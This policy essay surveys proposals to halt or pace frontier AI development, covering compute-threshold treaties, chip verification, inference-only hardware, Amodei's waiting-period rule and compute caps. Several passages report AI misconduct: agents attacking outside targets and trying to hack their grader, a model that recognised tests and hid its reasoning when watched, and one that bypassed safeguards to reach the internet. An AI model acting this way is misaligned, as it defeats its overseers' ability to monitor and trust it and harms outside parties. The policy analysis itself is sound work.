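The broadest public demand for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories, who agree on little else, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of today's neural networks, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions are met or how to enforce the ban.

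In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Anthropic asked in June for the option of a temporary pause, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). Anthropic said a real pause would need major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. It compared the problem to nuclear arms control but thought it would be harder, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

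### A ban on large training runs

MIRI's draft treaty is the fullest attempt to work out what such a prohibition would involve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country. The two would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A small council could more easily update the rules as the technology changes.

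The main rule limits the compute of each new training run. The last column below shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to do that much computation at 40% of their peak speed.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

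No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with that many could pass the lower threshold without permission in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the upper one. Most companies and universities could keep their small machines. But a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, has the raw speed of roughly 18 H100s, so its owner would have to move it to a monitored site.

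People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts specialised AI such as self-driving car software. But it would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services to look for forbidden work. Developers of approved models could use only training methods from an agreed list, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence that someone had broken the research rules.

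Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps that give little warning. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Their argument is a good reason to think a long halt needs research limits, but a weaker reason to think governments could enforce them on the thousands or tens of thousands of people who, by the draft's estimate, could contribute to such research.

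Against countries that refused to join, the coalition would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then use diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, its members could use other means to disrupt a project. Barnett says more explicitly that in extreme cases this might mean military force, as in the most extreme efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 was one such effort. It is much harder to believe that either superpower would bomb the other's data centres. The main deterrent between them would probably be the threat to restart development. Gan's model shows that this threat works only if they detect cheating early enough.

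The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't stop four more countries from getting the bomb. It credits most of the restraint to American power, since allies under American protection had less need for their own bomb. But three of the four countries never joined the treaty, and the other, North Korea, announced its withdrawal before its first test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so four looks like a partial success. A similar result for AI would still be a failure if one dangerous model anywhere could threaten everyone. The point about American power is less damaging to the draft, which also relies on the superpowers to offer countries that join security and access to AI infrastructure, and to pressure those that don't.

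They concede that neither superpower was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Why the line is below existing models

The 10²⁴ limit is about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. It is even below the compute used in two much smaller training runs from 2025, those of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

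Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They would rather lose some useful AI to a limit that is too low than set one too high, which they think could end in human extinction. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP considerably more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. And they want to stop before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because governments would then have to control who runs that model as well as who trains new ones.

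A low limit also gives inspectors some margin for error. Someone who secretly trains a model with twice the permitted compute will probably get a model weaker than the ones people already use, so inspectors could miss the first violation, and perhaps several more, without disaster. This margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient, which is another reason for the research restrictions.

*AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* argues that the higher a capability limit is set, the less warning everyone gets if a country breaks it. Each new model speeds up work on its successor, so going from 80% to 100% of a dangerous ability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. The essay draws on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which capped uranium enrichment far below weapons grade. By American estimates, this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for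 a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

The AI Futures Project would set the threshold much higher. In its plan for a temporary pause, which Semafor covered in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. As Gan summarises it, they pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The world would get much more use out of AI under this plan. But a model as good as the best experts could presumably do AI research, so inspectors would have to watch what existing models were doing from the first day of the pause.

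MIRI's draft may already face the same problem. In 2025, MIRI thought the plan would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that progress could make it less effective. If today's models already do as much AI research as OpenAI's figures imply, a ban on training new models would leave an important source of progress in place.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Inspectors would first have to find the chips that people already own. They could compare sales records with electricity use, ask intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for leads, and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that tax records would help too, since a business that buys $10 million of computers will almost certainly declare them to reduce its tax bill.

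Chips are harder to trace reliably when they are smuggled. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest in October of the owner of a Californian server business, accused of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In this and similar cases, investigators had to work out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the chips sent back no data. The paper proposes requiring chips to get authorisation over 5G phone networks. Governments could act before new chips are available. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, which could be in place within about a year.

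Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from old chips depends on the absolute number hidden, however small their share of the world's computing power. They are answering the view that old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon provide most of that power. About 6,600 H100-equivalents, or 1% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days if linked together.

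New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret today because these plants are too large and complex. If inspectors couldn't track the output of a known factory, governments could halt production there. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own factories.

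Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. In the usual kind of training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and begin again, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Power use is less regular during inference, when the chips answer customers' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can pick out the training rhythm when an operator claims to be running only inference. Over a long training run, the method caught most attempts at disguise within a day. It is promising because the meter need not reveal a company's data or its customers' questions. But detection would be harder than in the study if a government had years to find a way round the meter.

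| Task | Available now | Unsolved or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Business records, power data, intelligence, inspections | Chips that reliably prove their own location |
| Track new chips | Monitoring of a few factories and their suppliers | Access to factories in every country that has them |
| Tell training from inference | Inspectors on site, or switching the chips off | Meters and on-chip monitors that a state cannot fool |
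| Check research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Access to secret government laboratories |
| Confirm that someone has deleted a model | Nothing reliable | Any dependable method |

Switching the chips off is the crudest option. If two governments trusted no other method, each could disconnect its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Both countries would then lose the AI services they already use, so they would give up far more by halting.

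The most serious gap is a secret state programme. Barnett expects governments to resist inspections of military data centres, and points out that even a government with nothing to hide has to convince its rivals of that. He suggests satellite images, power grid studies and supply-chain records as partial substitutes. Inspections also have some precedent. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

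These methods work better against large programmes than small ones. A frontier run draws too much power to hide easily, but the roughly 6,600 smuggled chips in the example above would draw about 9 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. MIRI's low limit leaves more room for undetected cheating before anything dangerous happens, but makes each violation harder to detect.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher acknowledged doubts about whether some verification methods are feasible. Governments could start testing these methods without agreeing to a halt. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

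### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building much of the verification into the hardware. Chipmakers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, and owners would retire their old chips as the supply of new ones grew. The researchers call this a "hardwired pause" and expect it to last about ten years.

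Training a model requires repeatedly adjusting its parameters, while running it, known as inference, leaves them unchanged. An inference-only chip would make training impractical, even for someone with a great many of them. An AI system trying to train its successor would face the same obstacle as a person. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models.

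A simple version of the chip already exists. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, describes the HC1, which the Toronto company Taalas makes by etching Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently into silicon. The chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second per user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and the card draws about 200 watts. Its owner can fine-tune the model with small add-ons but can't replace it. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model. At the same density, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 350 chips.

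Few customers want a chip that can run only one model when a better model will appear within months. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a pause would remove this drawback. Companies could then keep earning money from existing models on cheaper hardware, which is a large part of why Fithian and Holliday think a pause would not crash the American economy.

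Inference-only chips would also address a weakness that Scher and colleagues admit in their plan. Their treaty lets countries keep their training chips under supervision, so a country that withdrew could restart quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or longer if the world had scrapped those chips and the factories' ability to make more. The hardwired pause wouldn't go that far, since chip factories would keep running and could presumably return to their old designs. But it would prevent the build-up of training capacity that, in Gan's model, makes an agreement harder to keep each month.

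Fithian's argument that inspectors could catch cheats depends on how large a secret training run must be to matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and a cheat would have to disguise a run of that size throughout. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 show the two with about the same amount, but either way a secret frontier run would use a noticeable share of any country's chips. The 6,600 hidden chips that could exceed MIRI's limit in five days would need about six years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

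That comparison holds only for today's methods. Suppose matching today's frontier models takes 100,000 chips for five months, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After five years, about 400 chips could match them in the same time, and after ten years, two chips could. At Patel and Han's much slower rate of 1.57 times a year, about 1,100 chips would still be needed after ten years. Eichengreen et al. accept that a pause of a decade or more depends on how fast efficiency improves. A hardwired pause without limits on research might therefore last only a few years. Surpassing today's models would take more chips than matching them, which would extend the pause somewhat.

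The three list other weaknesses. Governments would need a thorough census of the old chips and strict supervision of factories. The companies with approved models might become privileged monopolists, so regulators would have to stop them from exploiting their position. Leaders might also lack the patience to cooperate for ten years, especially if they expected a large gain from cheating. The three reply that countries would make the same choice repeatedly, under observation, and that a country that cheated for a quick gain could lose more later if the agreement collapsed. They would also consider international research sites where scientists could use training chips in the open.

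This plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check on the other. Fithian thinks a country that openly refused could still be slowed through the supply chain, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder.

### Developments that could end the option

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks what could make a halt impossible even if governments later wanted one. He identifies 15 developments in four groups and judges how hard each would be to undo.

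| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Operators learn to fool the monitors |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI and gains from longer reasoning | Training spreads over many small sites, or research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds one, releases one, or releases one that can survive on its own | | |
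| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI, or power spreads to more countries | Companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody will enforce the rules |

Political obstacles get the most attention, but several of them could disappear after an election or a frightening accident. The technical obstacles would last longer. Nobody can erase knowledge of a better algorithm, and developers make many copies of a model during training, so a government could never be sure that a rival had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, therefore lists the power to restrict inference among the capacities that governments may need.

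Some of these changes make others worse. Chips that governments can't find are more dangerous if better algorithms reduce the number needed. It also becomes harder to win voters' support for a halt as more people rely on AI at work or for companionship, which is one reason Barnett wants any halt to leave existing models running.

He thinks governments may pass the point of no return without noticing. Nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, how to predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to tell whether a model could set off rapid progress by itself. He advises governments to act early. They could trace existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, pay for research on monitoring, require developers to report what their models can do, and talk to China.

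Someone could make this argument in any year, since a danger that gives no warning could always be close. That would be a serious flaw if Barnett wanted an immediate halt on these grounds alone. It matters less for measures such as registering chips, which cost little and would be useful for other reasons, including enforcing export controls. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies, which has the clear drawback of making those companies more powerful.

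### How a halt would end

A government asked to give up a profitable technology will want to know for how long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for an answer in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specified conditions under which the treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending commitments dealt mainly with members that wanted to leave early.

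Finke proposes judging a condition for loosening an AI agreement in four ways, in order of importance:

1. It should accurately reflect whether the danger has fallen, even when companies are trying to meet it for their own reasons.
2. It should leave governments enough control over their own affairs.
3. Everyone should be able to tell when it holds.
4. Similar conditions should have worked before.

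The two conditions in the October 2025 statement meet these criteria unevenly. Scientific consensus is probably the more accurate guide to danger, but it is hard to tell when it exists. Governments could appoint a council of experts to decide, but they might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. Public support is easier to measure, for instance by referendum, but voters may be wrong about the danger. An alternative is to give the experts a list of specific problems to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. It would be easier to check whether these had been solved, provided people could agree beforehand on the right problems.

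Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including that researchers have shown for years that they can get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This condition is somewhat circular, because during the halt researchers could test their methods only on models no stronger than those already available, and a method that works on them might fail on a superintelligence. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be unable to solve the problem, and that researchers would have to trust them before knowing how to make them trustworthy.

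A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check. But companies that expected the agreement to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race, and everyone with an interest in the result would lobby over its renewal. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for a fixed period, and its members would set up a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for safe development by the end. This puts off the hardest decision, although the organisation should know more by then than the negotiators did.

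Members could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. Of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. Four months would let the leading countries respond to an outsider, but it would give their rivals inside the agreement little time to prepare for a renewed race.

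Ending a halt could be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an agreement could cause very rapid progress afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that waits at one level of ability while its computing power grows. Waiting adds risk because the current model could cause harm each month. Afterwards, the developer passes through each level faster, so it is exposed to the dangers there for less time. In the paper's example, the two effects cancel out for a pause that starts 12.8 months in. An earlier pause lowers the total risk and a later one raises it. This result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the risk of each step. If speed adds more risk than that, the rush after a pause could leave everyone worse off.

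If computing power did not grow during the pause, there would be no rush to catch up, but under the same model, waiting would then help only if people learnt something from it. Finke also proposes raising the compute limit in steps, each with its own condition, to avoid a sudden restart. The members would have to agree on a new limit at each step.

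## Could AI be slowed without being stopped?

If no level of ability is an obvious place to stop, governments could limit how fast ability grows. They could also set a series of gates and let developers through each one when they meet its conditions. Both are forms of pacing, and neither requires deciding in advance where AI development should end. Mistakes should also do less harm, since regulators who put one gate in the wrong place can move the next.

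A speed limit on AI ability is harder to define than a stopping point because it requires not only a ranking of models but also a unit for measuring how much they improve, which nobody has. Most proposals therefore limit something countable that drives progress, such as days or chips.

Pacing also works only if someone uses the extra time well. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away and the research needed to control it is four years away. Halving the speed of AI progress would delay dangerous AI until year four, when the research would be ready. But if AI does most of the safety research and the slowdown halves the speed of that research too, it will take eight years and still come too late. Most plans therefore exempt safety work from the slowdown.

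The idea has support inside the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, interprets the letter as a request for the option to slow down, which the government might never need to use.

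### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time. He compared studying the risks of AI agents on that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

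The essay's three steps were embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies and talks with authoritarian governments. The evaluators matter most for checking the other two steps, because with an employee's access they can see whether a company is keeping its promises. In the coordination step, companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

On 30 November he followed this with an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

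1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model has to wait before it can help to improve its successors.
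5. The government can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies, and states could go further, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The proposal's fifth principle resembles the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks, except that a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't propose values for them.

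Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China free to continue, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome a pause that bound everyone. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be made safe, or of how he would find out that he was wrong. The complaint is fair, because if nobody can make superintelligence safe in the extra time, slowing down only postpones the disaster.

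### A wait before each model helps build the next

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, though he says people often treat it as all or nothing. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

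He wants a principled line between these extremes. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, but it could use the model for safety work in the meantime. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

The rule counts days, so nobody has to measure how much AI research is done by AI. It also has more effect when progress is faster. Suppose people working without AI need six months to build a first model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The second model then arrives after nine months, the fifth after 11.6 and the tenth just before month 12. Now suppose each model must wait two and a half months before starting work, while its predecessors carry on. The second model arrives only about five weeks later than it would have without the wait, but the fifth arrives four months later and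 the tenth more than six. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research gives up little by accepting the rule, since on that view it will hardly slow anything.

Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Delay matters in reactors too, because under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds late, and without them a reactor could speed up too quickly for anyone to move the rods.

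Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout.

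These figures are medians of very wide distributions, produced by a model of unprecedented events. They also rest on the generous assumption that the 60 to 90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could improve a model in twenty small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by adding up all the gains since the last model that waited, but that would still require measuring ability.

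Auditors would also have to decide which tasks count as improving future models. Much AI research serves both safety and capability, so the exemption for safety work could become a large loophole. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these decisions with some practice.

### A limit relative to people

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

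Amodei wants to slow down so that safety research can catch up, after which companies could presumably go faster. But Altman and Brockman would want some limit even if alignment were solved, because they think humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding.

They don't give a number or say who would enforce the limit, and they concede that applying the standards will take judgement. A limit relative to people also needs a scale that works for both people and models. Their preferred measure, log-perplexity used alongside other tests, doesn't provide one. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, though the model was plainly not smarter than they were.

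For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. Monitoring is already a problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A gate that required positive evidence of monitorability might have stopped that release.

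### Capping the compute for AI research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the compute companies use to make AI more capable. The version of this plan it published in August, *How to pace the US frontier*, would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then do all the work and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would not need to classify every experiment. The safety share would start at only about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. Too much openness might discourage companies from using their best methods in safety experiments, so auditors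 could let them keep some details private.

Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause on frontier development. A government that had set up a system for pacing development could therefore halt it at short notice and later relax the limits gradually.

*How Much Slower Does Takeoff Go with 10× Less Compute?* uses the project's model to estimate the effect of cutting research compute to a tenth. Progress doesn't simply become ten times slower. With a tenth of the chips, a company can reach the same ability only by finding better software, which it does more slowly than before, though not necessarily ten times more slowly. The model's assumptions lead to

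N = (r × 10ᵇ)^(1/(1 + b))

where N is how many times slower progress becomes, r is the factor by which research effort falls, and b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If they never got harder, N would equal r. If they got harder extremely fast, N would approach 10. With r = 4 and b = 1, for example, N is about 6.3. The essay's own median is 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8, mostly because nobody knows how fast software is improving now.

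In the median estimate, 18 months of progress would take nine years. That delay is much longer than a waiting period would provide, but it requires an enormous cut in compute, and the estimate assumes that compute stays constant after the cut. The AI Futures Project's 5% is a share of a company's total compute, so the amount it allows would grow as the company bought more chips. If the total doubled every year, this growth would undo a tenfold cut in a little over three years.

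*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers slower growth in compute instead of a sudden cut. It concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. This conclusion depends on the contestable assumption that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. That assumption rules out runaway progress from software alone.

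A government could also tax research compute instead of rationing it. *How Should You Slow Down AI Progress If It Becomes Necessary?* combines a hard cap, for risks that might arise suddenly, with a progressive tax below it, for harms that grow gradually. The tax answers premise 1 well because each extra chip costs more than the last, and there is no point at which the tax makes one more chip illegal. The government would still have to choose a number for the cap.

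### Gates based on safety arguments

Under a gate based on safety arguments, a developer may continue only if assessors accept its case that the risk is low enough. In its August plan, the AI Futures Project called a limit on assessed risk probably the ideal system. Constant limits on compute cause most of their delay while AI is relatively weak. Gates can concentrate the delay later, when it is more useful because the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. Gates also reward developers for reducing risk in ways other than slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals could pass the next gate by withdrawing the model, or by switching to a less efficient design that people could understand better.

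By December the project had decided that such gates were the wrong way to pace AI for now, and Lifland listed this among the main disagreements with Amodei. The August plan had already given most of the reasons. Assessors would have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake. A government could also use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied equally to every company.

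Much would depend on those estimates. As an example, the project suggests limiting each company to an average risk of about 1% a month of an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies that each ran that risk for 17 months would reach a combined risk of about 40%. If assessors estimated 1% when the true monthly risk was 3%, the combined risk would be nearly 80%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

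Both sides agree that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but differ mainly over what to rely on first. Compute caps look like the better choice while nobody can estimate the risks well, because a crude limit that auditors can check is more useful than a precise limit that they can't. The Institute for Progress prefers a conditional version, in which companies would specify dangerous kinds of automated research in advance. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as new applications (IFP).

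### What companies have done so far

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Business Standard reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Altman and Brockman say the pause had "a real competitive cost", and use it to argue for shared standards.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It describes these steps as experiments, so it could abandon any of them.

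In Lifland's model, the six-week delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Other research at Anthropic continued, so the postponed run can presumably start with better methods and data. The delay may do more good through the security work than through the lost time.

Both companies have also admitted embedded evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October, and OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman announced OpenAI's decision soon after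 Amodei's first essay, which is some evidence that Amodei is right. But Mowshowitz notes that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more companies but requires less of them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have board committees oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*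 (2026) reports that a federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of early October.

In December the companies that signed the Accord agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord does not limit how fast they may develop AI. It could still help with pacing later, because a speed limit would need auditors who were already familiar with the companies.

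### Doubts about motives

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essays. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic because the law would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think an earlier call from Anthropic was a genuine call to slow down.

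Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Without such a law, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers around them do may also want a job at the company they are checking.

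These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary promises, and Amodei himself says that self-regulation isn't enough. They are weaker reasons to reject a law, which would still bind Anthropic if its interests changed. But the law's details would matter. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another for its own use, and he fears that any company could satisfy a risk-report requirement on paper.

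Other critics think the plan is too weak, whatever its motive. Representative Greg Casar responded to the second essay by renewing his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Rivals at home

Companies have less to gain from cheating on a slowdown than on a halt, because during a slowdown they can keep selling their current models and expect to build better ones. But a company that slows down alone can still lose customers, investors and researchers.

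AI companies cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

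A law that required every company to slow down would avoid most of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private deal. Passing one over Trump's opposition would be hard. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after the November elections. Wiblin thinks a bill could get the 60 votes it would normally need to pass the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as making companies secure their models against theft before they train more powerful ones. This requirement would be a gate that sceptics of AI risk could support.

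### Rivals abroad

A slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. These developers distil American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data after its price has fallen. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

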